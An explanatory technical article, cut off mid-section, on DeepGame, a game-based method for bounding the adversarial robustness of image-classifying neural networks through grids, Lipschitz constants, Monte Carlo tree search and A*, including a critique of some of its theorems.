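# DeepGame: verifying the robustness of neural networks as a two-player game

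## The two robustness questions and where the method came from

DeepGame is a method, and a piece of software, for measuring how much an input to a neural network can change before the network misclassifies it. Min Wu, Matthew Wicker, Wenjie Ruan, Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska described it in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), which the journal *Theoretical Computer Science* published in 2020. The method takes one input at a time, such as a photograph of a road sign, and uses two searches to narrow down the answer from above and below. One search looks for altered copies that the network misclassifies, which shows how small a change is enough to cause an error. The other works outward from the original and rules out smaller changes. Both searches treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a part of the image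 and the other alters values inside it.

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The picture is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, each giving the strength of one colour at one pixel, so a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a confidence for every label and returns the label with the highest confidence.

An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that has been changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Wu and colleagues open with a photograph of a traffic sign. A network trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a standard collection of more than 50,000 sign photographs, correctly labels it "go right or straight". After a change of 0.88 in L2 distance, a measure explained below, the network labels it "go left or straight". Wu's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Robustness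 Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), shows the sign again with a single pixel altered, about what a speck of mud or a drop of water might do. Wu and colleagues concede that the case is somewhat artificial, since a self-driving car would have other sensors, but they still take it as a reason to strengthen these networks before anyone relies on them in traffic.

### Measuring a change, and ruling one out

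Suppose an alteration raises one value of the input by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- L0 distance counts the changed values: 2.
- L1 distance adds up the changes: 0.7.
- L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4²: 0.5.
- L∞ distance is the largest single change: 0.4.

Some tools measure L0 by counting changed pixels instead of changed values, and a colour pixel holds three values. A one-pixel change can therefore have an L2 distance of 0.88, because three values that each change by at most 1 can give an L2 distance of up to about 1.73.

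The choice of measure depends on what might go wrong. Wu suggests L0 for something that covers part of the lens, because the covered patch stays the same size, and L∞ for a change in brightness, which changes every pixel by a similar amount. DeepGame's guarantees hold for L1, L2 and L∞ but not for L0, because they depend on a limit to how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, and L0 does not measure how much a value has changed.

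None of these distances models human eyesight well, which matters because an adversarial example, strictly defined, must be an input that a person would still label as before. Wu's definition includes this condition, with a "human decision oracle" that supplies the right answer. No program can consult such an oracle for every altered image, so in practice the assumption is that any input within a search distance d of the original should keep its label. If the user sets d too high, some of the "misclassifications" will be pictures that a person could not recognise either.

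An attack searches for an altered input that the network gets wrong. If it finds one, the nearest adversarial example can be no farther away than that input, which gives an upper bound on that distance. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) point out in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that attack methods may find adversarial examples efficiently, but failing to find any doesn't show that none exist. Verification has to rule out every adversarial example within some distance, which gives a lower bound. This is much harder, since even a tiny neighbourhood of an image contains infinitely many possible inputs.

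### The maximum safe radius

Take an input α, a distance measure Lk, a search distance d and a wrong class c. Let adv(α, c) be the set of all inputs within distance d of α that the network assigns to class c. The maximum safe radius (MSR) is the distance from α to the nearest of them:

MSR(k, d, α, c) = min { ‖α − α′‖ₖ : α′ in adv(α, c) }

The MSR is the radius at which a ball growing around the original image first touches an adversarial example.

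If the set is empty, it has no minimum, so Wu and colleagues set the MSR to d + ε, where ε is any positive number. This value means only "more than d", since the nearest adversarial example could be just outside the search distance or far beyond it. They can't use d itself because that would mean there is an adversarial example at a distance of exactly d.

The formula concerns a single wrong class. An image that is safe up to some distance against the label "go left or straight" may fail at a much smaller distance against another label, so safety against any misclassification depends on the smallest radius over all wrong classes. The authors call this the non-targeted case and treat it in the same way.

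### Feature robustness

The MSR lets the changes fall anywhere in the image. The second quantity asks what happens when they may not. Divide the input into features, meaning disjoint groups of pixels or input values, and let an opponent decide which feature may change. Feature robustness (FR) is the distance needed to reach an adversarial example against that opponent. The paper defines it by a pair of formulas that refer to each other. Leaving out the symbols that stay fixed, they are:

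FR(α) = max over features λ of xFR(λ, α)

xFR(λ, α) = min over α′ of { ‖α − α′‖ₖ + FR(α′) }

Here α′ must differ from α, but only inside λ, and must stay within d of the original image. If α is already an adversarial example, xFR is 0 and the process stops. If no change confined to λ leads to an adversarial example, xFR is d + ε, as before.

The opponent names a feature, trying to make the total distance as large as possible. The searcher then changes something inside that feature, adding the size of the change to the total, which it tries to keep small. If the network still gives the right label, the opponent names a feature again.

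The opponent gains nothing by switching features, as long as the searcher may change a whole feature at once. The searcher never has to go farther than the nearest adversarial example inside the first feature named, and the opponent can force the searcher to go that far by naming the same feature every time. Feature robustness therefore equals the largest of the features' individual safe radii. The paper introduces this largest radius as a "simpler variant", written FR′, and uses it in its worked example.

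The MSR never exceeds feature robustness. Every successful route ends at an adversarial example. The total length of its steps is at least the straight-line distance from the original image to that example, which is at least the MSR. If no route succeeds, feature robustness is d + ε, and the MSR is never more than that. When the whole image counts as one feature, the two are equal.

### A cat, some grass and a budget

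The paper's Example 1 divides a picture into four features called Sky, Trees, Cat and Grass. For simplicity it uses L0 distance, which counts changed pixels. L0 is the only measure the guarantees don't cover, so the example illustrates only the definitions. Changing two pixels anywhere in the picture is enough to cause a misclassification, so the MSR is 2. Within a single feature, the searcher must change three pixels for Sky, four for Trees, three for Cat and five for Grass. The two pixels must therefore lie in different features. Feature robustness is 5, the number for Grass.

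Wu and colleagues then introduce a budget d′, the amount of change actually available to someone who wants to cause an error. It can be smaller than the search distance d. Their three cases are these:

| Search distance d | Budget d′ | Feature robustness | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none set | 4 + ε | No change of up to four pixels inside Grass alters the label |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | Every feature gives way within the budget, so confining the changes to one feature does not help |
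| 10 | 4 | 5 | Confining the changes to Grass prevents a misclassification; in any other feature four pixels are enough |

In both the first and third cases, Grass is robust to changes to four pixels, but only the search with d = 10 went far enough to establish that it fails at five. Changing a single pixel, which is below the MSR, would not change the classification, wherever in the picture that pixel was.

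The authors call the third situation "controllable", because a suitable choice of feature keeps the network right. This is useful in practice only where somebody can choose which part of the image changes, and nobody chooses where mud lands on a road sign. Feature robustness seems more useful as a description of what a classification depends on, which Wu gives as part of her motivation. She writes that a human driver ignores everything outside the sign, whereas some well-trained networks in her experiments gave background pixels more weight than the object in the middle. For that purpose, though, the single number gives rather little information. It is the maximum, so it describes only the most robust feature and leaves out the 3 for Sky and Cat, and anyone looking for weak spots needs the separate radii.

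### Dividing an input into features

The definition requires only that the features cover every input value and do not overlap. Any method that divides the input this way works, for images or other kinds of data, and the paper illustrates three such methods.

The first approach starts from a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how strongly it affects the network's output. DeepGame adapts these scores from L0-TRE, a tool for measuring robustness in L0 distance that Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. To score a pixel, L0-TRE tries the values it could take while keeping the rest of the image fixed, and records the largest drop in the network's confidence in its original label. DeepGame then ranks the pixels by score and divides the ranking into sections, each of which is a feature. On a picture of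 a ship, the most influential of ten features roughly traced the ship's outline. This approach uses the responses of the network under test, and Wu and colleagues call it grey-box.

Their black-box alternative uses no information from the network. It relies on the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), an older computer-vision algorithm that finds patches lighter or darker than their surroundings and marks each with a keypoint. A keypoint has a position, a size and a strength, and can still be detected after the image is shifted, rotated or rescaled. The authors regard SIFT as a reasonable proxy for human perception. Keypoints alone do not cover the whole image, so Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, placed a bell-shaped probability curve over each one. The curve's width depends on the keypoint's size and its weight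 on the keypoint's strength, so pixels near prominent keypoints get the highest probability.

The third method groups pixels into superpixels, small patches of similar colour, with a standard clustering algorithm (K-means).

Feature robustness depends on how the image is divided into features. Splitting a feature in two leaves the searcher less room in each half, so a finer division can raise the value but never lower it. Values from different divisions of the same image are therefore not comparable, even for the same network. The MSR does not have this problem because its definition does not involve features.

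### The earlier tools and the authors

DeepGame grew out of several tools by overlapping groups of authors. The oldest is DLV (Deep Learning Verification), which Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues presented in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016, published at a conference in 2017). The user specifies a region around an image where the label should stay the same, and a family of manipulations such as scratches or changes of camera angle. DLV replaces the region with a finite set of points and searches them exhaustively, analysing the network layer by layer using Z3, a program that solves logical constraints. If the region contains a misclassification that these manipulations can produce, DLV will find it, provided the steps are small enough that the label can't change undetected between neighbouring points.

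That proviso was one weakness, and the large number of points to search was another. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes how the later game papers dealt with both. They used a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's output can change, which can guarantee that the steps are small enough. They made the search more manageable with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples random lines of play and concentrates on the promising ones.

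Wicker and colleagues published the first of those game papers in 2018, along with a tool called SafeCV. One player picks a SIFT feature, and the other picks pixels within it and a direction of change. The second player can cooperate, oppose or choose at random, though the software implemented only cooperation. In practice, SafeCV found adversarial examples, which gave upper bounds on the MSR.

Two further tools, DeepGO and L0-TRE, date from 2018. DeepGO, from Ruan and colleagues' reachability paper, computes the range of outputs a network can produce over a region of inputs. It uses a Lipschitz constant to draw a saw-toothed line that is certain to lie below the true output, then refines the line where it dips lowest. The amount of computation hardly depends on the size of the network, but it does depend on how many input values vary, which Wu names as the tool's main restriction. DeepGame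 relies on the paper's proof that common types of network layer have a Lipschitz constant. L0-TRE, which also provides the saliency scores, already used a maximum safe radius with upper and lower bounds that converge on it, but only for L0 distance. It also averaged the radius over a test set to describe the network rather than a single image.

Wu and colleagues list their paper's changes to SafeCV. It introduces feature robustness and, to compute it, a first player who competes with the second. It also gives algorithms for lower as well as upper bounds, proves in detail how large the error can be, and removes the random player.

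Wu is the paper's first author, and Kwiatkowska, who supervised her doctorate, is the corresponding author. Wicker worked on it as a visiting undergraduate at Oxford. The work forms chapter 5 of Wu's thesis, between a chapter on L0 distance and one that extends the game to video. In the thesis, Wu describes the concept and algorithms as joint work with her co-authors. She lists as her own contributions the code for the lower bounds in both versions of the game and all the experimental results produced with the tool. She does not list the upper-bound search among them. SafeCV, whose code Wicker hosts, already contained a Monte Carlo tree search for upper bounds.

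## Replacing all possible inputs by a grid, and what that guarantees

The maximum safe radius is a minimum over infinitely many inputs. DeepGame checks only the points of a regular grid around the original image and uses Lipschitz constants to rule out undetected label changes between them.

### How far a confident answer reaches

Write N(α, c) for the network's confidence in class c on input α. The network is Lipschitz continuous for the distance Lk if every class c has a constant ħ(c) such that, for any two inputs α and α′,

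|N(α′, c) − N(α, c)| ≤ ħ(c) · ‖α′ − α‖ₖ

With a constant of 1.5, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 changes the confidence in c by at most 0.15. Any larger number is also a valid constant, and the smallest valid one is called tight. Huang's talk slides, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, list the common layer types that have such constants, though the constants may be large.

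The confidence margin g(α′) is the gap between the network's score for its chosen class on α′ and its score for the runner-up. Suppose the chosen class is A and take any rival B. If the input moves a distance r, A's score falls by at most ħ(A)·r and B's rises by at most ħ(B)·r. The gap between them therefore closes by at most (ħ(A) + ħ(B))·r. Since A leads every rival by at least g(α′), no rival can overtake it within the radius

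g(α′) / max over c ≠ A of (ħ(A) + ħ(c))

If the margin is 0.6 and all the constants are 1.5, the radius is 0.6/(1.5 + 1.5) = 0.2. One run of the network is then enough to guarantee that every input within 0.2 of α′ has the same label as α′. The true safe distance may be much larger, because the formula assumes that the two scores move in opposite directions at their maximum rates over the whole distance.

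### The grid and the balls that cover it

The grid has a step τ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. A grid point is an input within the search distance d of the original input, where each value differs from the original value by a whole multiple of τ. The grid divides the space into cubic cells with sides of length τ.

Rounding each value of any input to the nearest grid value changes that value by at most τ/2. The rounded input is therefore at most ½d(k, τ) from the original, where d(k, τ) = (nτᵏ)^(1/k) and n is the number of input values. Balls of that radius around the grid points thus cover the space between them.

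| Distance | d(k, τ) | With 784 values | Radius of each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | nτ | 784τ | 392τ |
| L2 | √n · τ | 28τ | 14τ |
| L∞ | τ | τ | ½τ |

Wu and colleagues use only grid points inside the search region. This leaves a small gap at the edge, because the grid point nearest to an input there can lie just outside the region. Extending the grid outwards by ½d(k, τ) and adding 0 and 1 to the values each pixel may take closes the gap.

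d(k, τ) is the length of a cell's diagonal. In her thesis, Wu describes it as the distance between neighbouring grid points, which is right for opposite corners of a cell. Neighbours along a single axis are only τ apart, and under L2 with 784 values the diagonal is 28 times as long.

In the example above, the ball's radius may not exceed 0.2. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the radius is 14τ, so the step τ can be at most about 0.014. Each pixel then has roughly 70 steps from black to white, and a grid over all possible pictures would have about 70⁷⁸⁴ points, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

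A Lipschitz constant applies only to a particular distance measure. The L2 distance between two such pictures can be 28 times their L∞ distance, so an L2 constant of 1.5 guarantees only an L∞ constant of 42. With that constant and the same margin, the largest permitted step under L∞ is again about 0.014. A step of 0.4, which would need far less computation, would be permitted only if the L∞ constants were as small as the L2 ones.

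### Theorems 1 and 2

The grid safe radius (FMSR) is the distance from the original image to the nearest adversarial example on the grid, or d + ε if the grid contains none. Theorem 1 relates it to the MSR.

FMSR is never below MSR, and this half of the relation needs no condition. Every grid point is also an input, so the nearest adversarial grid point can't be closer than the nearest adversarial example.

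Wu and colleagues introduce the "misclassification aggregator". A grid point is an aggregator for a radius β if, whenever the network misclassifies any input within β of the grid point, it also misclassifies the grid point. So if the network classifies an aggregator correctly, it also classifies every input within β of that point correctly.

Suppose every grid point is an aggregator for the radius ½d(k, τ). The nearest adversarial example, at distance MSR from the original input, lies within ½d(k, τ) of some grid point. Because that grid point is an aggregator, the network misclassifies it too. It is at most MSR + ½d(k, τ) from the original input, so FMSR is at most MSR + ½d(k, τ).

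What remains is to find out when grid points are aggregators, and the confidence margin supplies the answer. It is enough that the label can't change anywhere in the ball:

½d(k, τ) ≤ g(α′) / max over c ≠ N(α′) of (ħ(N(α′)) + ħ(c))

where N(α′) is the class the network chooses for α′. Theorem 1 puts the pieces together. If this inequality holds for every grid point α′ in the search region, then

FMSR − ½d(k, τ) ≤ MSR ≤ FMSR

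The MSR concerns one particular wrong class, but the definition of an aggregator guarantees only that the grid point has some wrong label. The margin condition makes the label constant throughout the ball, so the grid point has the same wrong label as the adversarial example.

Theorem 2 gives the same error for feature robustness, under the same condition. Restricting the search to grid points can only increase the distance needed. Conversely, rounding an adversarial example to the grid leaves untouched pixels unchanged, so a change confined to one feature stays within that feature.

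### Testing the condition

The inequality has to hold at every grid point in the search region, including the misclassified points and their correctly classified neighbours. The definitions above are enough to show that this is a strict requirement.

If the grid contains an adversarial example, a path leads from it back to the original image, with each step moving one pixel one grid step, τ, closer to its original value. Every image on the path is a grid point and is no farther from the original than the adversarial example, so the whole path stays inside the search region. The network misclassifies the first image and classifies the last one correctly, so the path must include two consecutive images, q and p, where the network misclassifies q and classifies p correctly. These two images differ by τ in a single pixel, so the distance between them is τ under L1, L2 and L∞.

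Under L2 with 784 pixels, the ball around p has a radius of 14τ, so q lies well inside it. If p met the condition, every input in that ball, including q, would have p's label. But q has a different label, so p can't meet the condition.

The shortfall can be calculated. Let A be the label at p and B the label at q. The condition requires A to lead B at p by at least ½d(k, τ)·(ħ(A) + ħ(B)), and B to lead A at q by at least as much. Between the two points the difference between the scores must therefore change by d(k, τ)·(ħ(A) + ħ(B)). Over a distance of τ, however, it can change by no more than τ·(ħ(A) + ħ(B)). Both points can meet the condition only if

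d(k, τ) ≤ τ

Under L2 with 784 pixels, this would mean 28τ ≤ τ. In the running example, A would have to lead by 0.6 at p and B by 0.6 at q, a swing of 1.2. A step of 1/70 permits a swing of only 3/70, or about 0.04. Making the step smaller doesn't help, because τ appears on both sides. Under L1 the left side would be 784τ, which is worse.

Under L∞ the two sides are equal, so the condition can be met, but only if the scores change at the maximum rate between p and q and the class boundary runs exactly along the face between their two cells. The condition is slightly easier to meet if it applies only to correctly classified grid points, which is all that the definition of an aggregator requires. But the boundary must then stay out of the cells around those points, and a boundary that depends on many pixels at once will usually cut through some of those cells. Under L2 this relaxation does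 not help, because p alone fails the condition.

For L1 and L2, the condition of Theorem 1 can therefore hold for an input with more than one value only if the grid contains no adversarial example. In that case, apart from the gap at the rim, the search region contains none either, so MSR and FMSR both equal d + ε and there is no error to bound. The theorem is true, but it gives no error bound for any image that has an adversarial grid point within the search distance. Theorem 2 has the same condition and therefore the same limitation. Wu's thesis and Huang's slides also state the main theorem with this condition.

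A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast scores change, so a confident label will persist for some distance. Bounding the error in the radius would require a lower limit on how fast the wrong class pulls ahead once the boundary is crossed. Lipschitz continuity does not rule out a small pocket of barely misclassified inputs between grid points.

The centre of a grid cell that has the original image as a corner is 14τ from every corner, or 0.2 in the running example. A ball of misclassified inputs with radius 0.19 around that centre contains no grid point, yet its nearest point is 0.01 from the original image. If these are the only misclassified inputs, the MSR is 0.01, while FMSR is d + ε. With constants of 1.5, the margin of the original image is then at most 0.03, far below the required 0.6. Checking the margins would therefore reveal a possible problem that checking only the labels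 at the grid points would miss.

### What the grid still establishes

A misclassified grid point is itself an adversarial example, so its distance from the original input is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius (MSR). This holds for any grid step and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or a margin.

Checking grid points can also certify that a whole ball of radius r is safe. If the network labels every grid point within r + ½d(k, τ) correctly and with the required margin, there is no adversarial example within r, and r is a lower bound on the MSR. The check extends beyond r because an input just inside the ball may round to a grid point outside it. The guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but it becomes harder to obtain near the class boundary, where the margin shrinks to zero.

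Part of the theorem's lower bound holds even when the condition fails. Suppose an adversarial example has a large enough margin in favour of its wrong label to satisfy the inequality. The nearest grid point then has the same wrong label, so FMSR is at most ½d(k, τ) more than the distance to that example. In the running example, ½d(k, τ) is 0.2, so if FMSR is 1.0, any adversarial example within 0.8 of the original must have a margin below 0.6. The grid can miss examples with such small margins at any distance from the original.

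Both bounds converge as τ shrinks. The FMSR comes down to the MSR because any input that the network gets definitely wrong is surrounded by others with the same wrong label, and a fine enough grid has a point among them. The lower bound converges because, exact ties aside, every ball smaller than the MSR has a positive smallest margin, which a fine enough grid can certify. Since the certificate excludes every wrong label, its limit is the smallest MSR over all wrong classes. Convergence doesn't give a fixed error for a given step, because how fine the grid must be depends on how the margins behave near the boundary, which is unknown before searching there.

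Ordinary image files store each value in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels, so a grid with a step of 1/255 contains every image such a file can hold. If those are the only inputs of interest, FMSR at that step is the exact answer and needs no Lipschitz constant, though the grid still has an enormous number of points.

*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) also uses a Lipschitz constant, but it divides the input region into boxes of unequal size. For each box, it takes the network's output at the centre and subtracts the Lipschitz constant times half the box's diagonal, which gives a lower bound on the output throughout the box. It splits the boxes with the lowest bounds and discards those that can't contain the minimum. Once a box's diagonal is no longer than 2ε divided by the constant, its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by at most ε. This guarantee is about the size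 of the output, which a Lipschitz constant controls directly, so it avoids the difficulty that affects a guarantee about distance. The method is meant for inputs with few dimensions.

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds the nearest adversarial input without a grid or a Lipschitz constant. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A yes-or-no variable for each unit records which of the two it does, and a mixed-integer solver, which handles whole-number and continuous unknowns together, searches for the input. The distance to that input is the MSR itself, but solving such a problem exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. A hybrid version with fewer yes-or-no variables cut the running time by a factor of up to six.

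### Where Lipschitz constants come from

Wu names the assumed Lipschitz constant as the main potential limitation of her methods and lists several tools that can estimate one. For ReLU networks, Fast-Lin replaces each unit whose state is uncertain with straight-line bounds, and Fast-Lip bounds the network's gradient to bound how fast its output can change. CROWN extends the straight-line bounds to other activation functions and lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes. Wu also lists DeepGO, the authors' earlier reachability tool.

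A certificate based on a loose Lipschitz constant is still valid, but it takes more computation. If the constants in the running example were 15 instead of 1.5, the safe radius would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 and the step from 1/70 to 1/700. The number of grid values along one pixel's axis is proportional to the constant, so over 784 pixels, doubling the constant multiplies the number of grid points by about 2⁷⁸⁴. Wu writes that the number of grid points is proportional to the constant, but this is true only along a single axis. Once the constants exceed about 5.5, the step in this example drops below 1/255, and the grid becomes finer than the differences an 8-bit picture can record.

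Wu and colleagues reply that their approach needs only some Lipschitz constant, not a tight one. They assume that a constant exists and work with a chosen step τ. This is enough for convergence, since some step is small enough for any given ball inside the MSR. But to know whether the chosen step is small enough, a user has to find a numerical value for the constant and compare it with the margins. Without this check, a search that finds no adversarial example has covered only the grid points.

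*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so most methods compute a reasonably low upper bound instead. The least computationally demanding approach estimates a constant for each layer and multiplies them together. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this product can be loose. If each of ten layers contributes a factor twice as large as necessary, the result is about a thousand times too high. The review also covers CLEVER, which estimates the constant statistically from sampled gradients. Its estimates are often close but carry no formal guarantee. For a certificate, the missing guarantee is a worse fault than looseness, because a constant that is too small produces a "safe" radius that is too large.

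LipSDP, from 2019, treats all the layers together as one semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose constraints apply to whole matrices. Its bounds are usually much tighter than the product of the layers' separate bounds, but the problem grows with the depth of the network. LipMIP is exact for ReLU networks on a bounded region, but it also needs a lot of computation.

Later methods mostly aim for bounds close to LipSDP's with less computation. ECLipsE works through the layers in stages, and ECLipsE-Fast uses an explicit formula for each stage. Syed and Hu (2025) rate ECLipsE-Fast as much more scalable than ECLipsE in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares several methods on randomly generated networks with five inputs and two outputs, with ten minutes allowed per run. SeqLip, an older method, failed on networks with as few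 as five layers. LipSDP was reasonably accurate, but the computation it needed grew quickly with network size, while ECLipsE-Fast finished almost instantly. The most accurate of the paper's own variants took slightly longer than ECLipsE and matched or improved on the bounds from a standard version of LipSDP. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes EP-LipSDP, which recasts LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem and keeps its optimal bound.

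Two ideas from research on Lipschitz constants would suit a grid certificate. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* computes constants that are valid only in a region around an input, which is enough to certify one image. These can be much smaller than constants for the whole input space. Entesari and colleagues apply LipSDP to a chosen combination of outputs, which could be the difference between two class scores. The constant for that difference is never larger than the sum ħ(A) + ħ(B). If 1.5 is a valid L2 constant for the network's whole list of scores, the difference between any two of them has a constant of at most 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1, whereas the sum would be 3. The safe radius in the running example then grows from 0.2 to about 0.28, and the permitted step grows proportionally. The condition would still fail next to the class boundary, because q would remain inside p's ball however tight the constant.

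## The game and the three searches that bound its value

Even with a coarse step, the grid around an image has too many points to check one by one. DeepGame explores the grid as a game tree, in which each branch is a sequence of small changes to the original image.

### One round of play

The game starts from the original image. Player I picks a feature, then Player II picks one input value inside that feature and raises or lowers it by the grid step τ. The players keep alternating, and Player I may pick the same feature again. The game ends when the network assigns the image to the wrong class under study, or when the image is more than d away from the original. The turn order comes from the SafeCV game of Wicker and colleagues.

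The reward is the distance between the final image and the original. Wu and colleagues describe it as accumulating along a path, but their formula compares only those two images, so detours don't affect it. If a player chooses moves at random, the reward of a position is the average of the rewards of the possible next positions, weighted by their probabilities. Randomness brings no advantage, because an optimal player can choose one fixed move for each position, regardless of the earlier moves.

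The rest of this section uses a toy example in which a picture has two features, Sign and Background, with one input value each. At position (s, b), Sign has been raised by s steps and Background by b steps. The network misclassifies the picture if both values are raised by at least one step, if Sign alone is raised by at least three, or if Background alone is raised by at least four. Lowering a value never causes an error. The search distance is 10τ, and distances are L1 unless stated otherwise.

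The ending rule has a small gap because Player II could raise a value and lower it again forever. This contradicts the paper's claim that every endless play passes a point where it can stop. Forbidding any move back towards the original value closes the gap. The players can still reach every grid point, because they can move each value straight to its target. The checks below assume this extra rule.

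### Playing together and playing against each other

For the maximum safe radius, both players try to minimize the reward. Theorem 3 states that the value of this cooperative game is the grid safe radius, FMSR. No play can end in a misclassification at a smaller distance, because every position is a grid point. The players can move directly to the nearest adversarial grid point, because no position on the way is farther from the original input than that point. In the toy case, Player I chooses Sign and then Background, Player II raises each value once, and the game ends at (1, 1) with a reward of 2τ.

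Because the two players have the same aim, they act as one player, and taking turns organises the search by feature without changing its answer. The theorem also holds when the distance measure changes. Under L2, the point (1, 1) is √2τ (about 1.41τ) from the original, and the game's payoff there is exactly that distance.

For feature robustness, Player I tries to make the reward large. By Theorem 4, the value of this competitive game equals feature robustness on the grid, written FFR. In the toy case, Player I names Background every time, and Player II needs four steps. No other strategy gives Player I a larger reward, because any four upward steps cause an error. The value is 4τ, which is also the larger of the two single-feature radii.

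That agreement depends on the shortcut through (1, 1). Suppose the network errs only when Sign is up by three steps or Background by four. Player I can name Sign twice and Background three times, which brings play to (2, 3) without an error. The sixth step causes the first error, so the game is worth 6τ. The definition of feature robustness still gives 4τ, because it lets the searcher change a feature by any number of steps in one move, so the opponent can't switch features partway through. Theorem 4 therefore does not hold in general with single-step moves.

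The game's value can exceed FFR but never fall below it, because Player I can always stay with the most robust feature. An upper bound on the game's value is therefore also an upper bound on FFR, but a lower bound on the game's value may not be a lower bound on FFR. In the altered toy case, 5τ is a lower bound on the game's value but not on FFR.

Under L2, the definition also adds up the lengths of successive moves, while the game measures the distance between the original and final images. Changing four pixels of one feature by one step each, in four separate moves, gives a total length of 4τ, but the final image is only 2τ from the original. The definition also gives 2τ, because one of its moves can change all four pixels together. The two measurements therefore agree as long as Player I keeps to one feature. If Player I switches features, they still differ in the altered toy case, where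 Player I can make play end at (2, 4). That point is √20τ, or about 4.5τ, from the original, while the definition gives 4τ.

### Why nobody solves the game exactly

The time needed to solve either game is polynomial in d/τ and exponential in the number of input values (Theorem 5). Each value can take at most about 2d/τ + 1 levels, so n values have at most about (2d/τ + 1)^n combinations. For a fixed n, this is a polynomial in d/τ of degree n, and n is 784 for a small greyscale picture.

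The game tree has roughly mʰ nodes, where m is the number of input values and h is the length of the longest play. Wu and colleagues estimate about 1000²⁰ nodes, or 10⁶⁰, for small images such as their traffic signs, and 50000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, for the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used in recognition contests. Much of the tree is repetition, because the same 20 steps, each on a different value, can be taken in 20! orders (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸), all of which lead to the same image.

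The length of play also depends on the distance measure. With d = 20τ, the twentieth outward step reaches the edge of the search region under L1. Under L2, reaching the edge takes 400 steps if each step changes a different value, because √400 = 20. A tree of that depth would have far more than 1000²⁰ nodes.

DeepGame therefore rules out the usual exact methods and uses "anytime" algorithms, which a user can stop at any moment to take the best answer so far. More running time can improve that answer but never make it worse. If DeepGame's upper and lower bounds meet, they give the grid's value, which still differs from the true radius by whatever error the grid introduces.

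### Monte Carlo tree search for upper bounds

The upper bounds come from Monte Carlo tree search, which samples random lines of play. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, attribute much of the interest in it to its success at computer Go. For every position in the part of the tree built so far, DeepGame stores the total r of the rewards seen below it, the number of visits n and the best input found. It then repeats four steps:

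1. Selection: starting from the original image, move down the tree until reaching a position with no children.
2. Expansion: add all the positions that one move can reach from there.
3. Simulation: from each new position, let both players move at random until play ends.
4. Backpropagation: pass the final distance and the final image back up to the original, updating r, n and the best input on the way.

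During selection, a child o′ of position o gets the weight

v(o, o′) = d · n(o′)/r(o′) + √(2 ln n(o) / n(o′))

The average reward below the child is r(o′)/n(o′), so the first term is larger for children from which play has ended close to the original image, and the second is larger for children with few visits. The common form of the algorithm picks the child with the largest weight, but DeepGame picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight.

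Suppose d is 10τ and a position has been visited six times. One child has four of those visits and an average distance of 3τ, and the other has two visits and an average distance of 5τ. Their weights are 3.33 + 0.95 = 4.28 and 2.00 + 1.34 = 3.34, so the search picks the first, more promising child about 56% of the time.

In the cooperative game, every misclassified image that a simulation finds lies on the grid, so its distance is an upper bound on FMSR. The program keeps the nearest one found so far. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping at a time limit or after 1/ε rounds without improvement (100 rounds for ε = 0.01). Neither rule shows how far the bound still is from FMSR.

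The paper makes the same claim for the competitive game in its Lemma 12, but random play can produce a false upper bound. At the start of the toy game, the tree branches on whether Player I names Sign or Background. In the Background branch, Player II may raise Background, Player I may then name Sign, and Player II may raise that too. Play then ends at (1, 1), only 2τ away. If every choice is a coin toss, this happens one time in eight, and the Sign branch has the same chance of ending there. When both branches end there, the program takes the larger of their values for Player I. Both are 2τ, so it reports 2τ as an upper bound, although the game's value is 4τ.

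The lemma's short proof reuses the argument from the cooperative game that any simulation gives an upper bound. That argument requires Player I to play well, and a random Player I loses the advantage of choosing the feature. As the tree grows, the program replaces random choices with better ones, and the reported value can rise back towards 4τ. The value therefore doesn't always decrease, and it isn't an upper bound throughout the search. Wu restates the lemma unchanged in her thesis.

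The tool seems to avoid this problem. As Wu and colleagues describe their experiments, it keeps a separate upper bound on the safe radius of each feature and reports the largest. The distance to an adversarial example that alters only Background is a sound upper bound for Background, regardless of who made the moves. In the toy case, the bounds can't fall below 3τ for Sign or 4τ for Background, so the larger one is never below the correct value of 4τ. This procedure computes feature robustness directly from the single-feature radii, so the failure of Theorem 4 doesn't affect it.

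### Admissible A* for lower bounds on the safe radius

For its lower bound, the cooperative game uses A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of all positions at the ends of the branches explored so far. It repeatedly takes the one with the smallest estimated total distance and adds its neighbours to the list, with each input value in each feature raised and lowered by τ. DeepGame's estimate for a position α′ is

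‖α′ − α‖ₖ + g(α′) / max over c of (ħ(N(α′)) + ħ(c))

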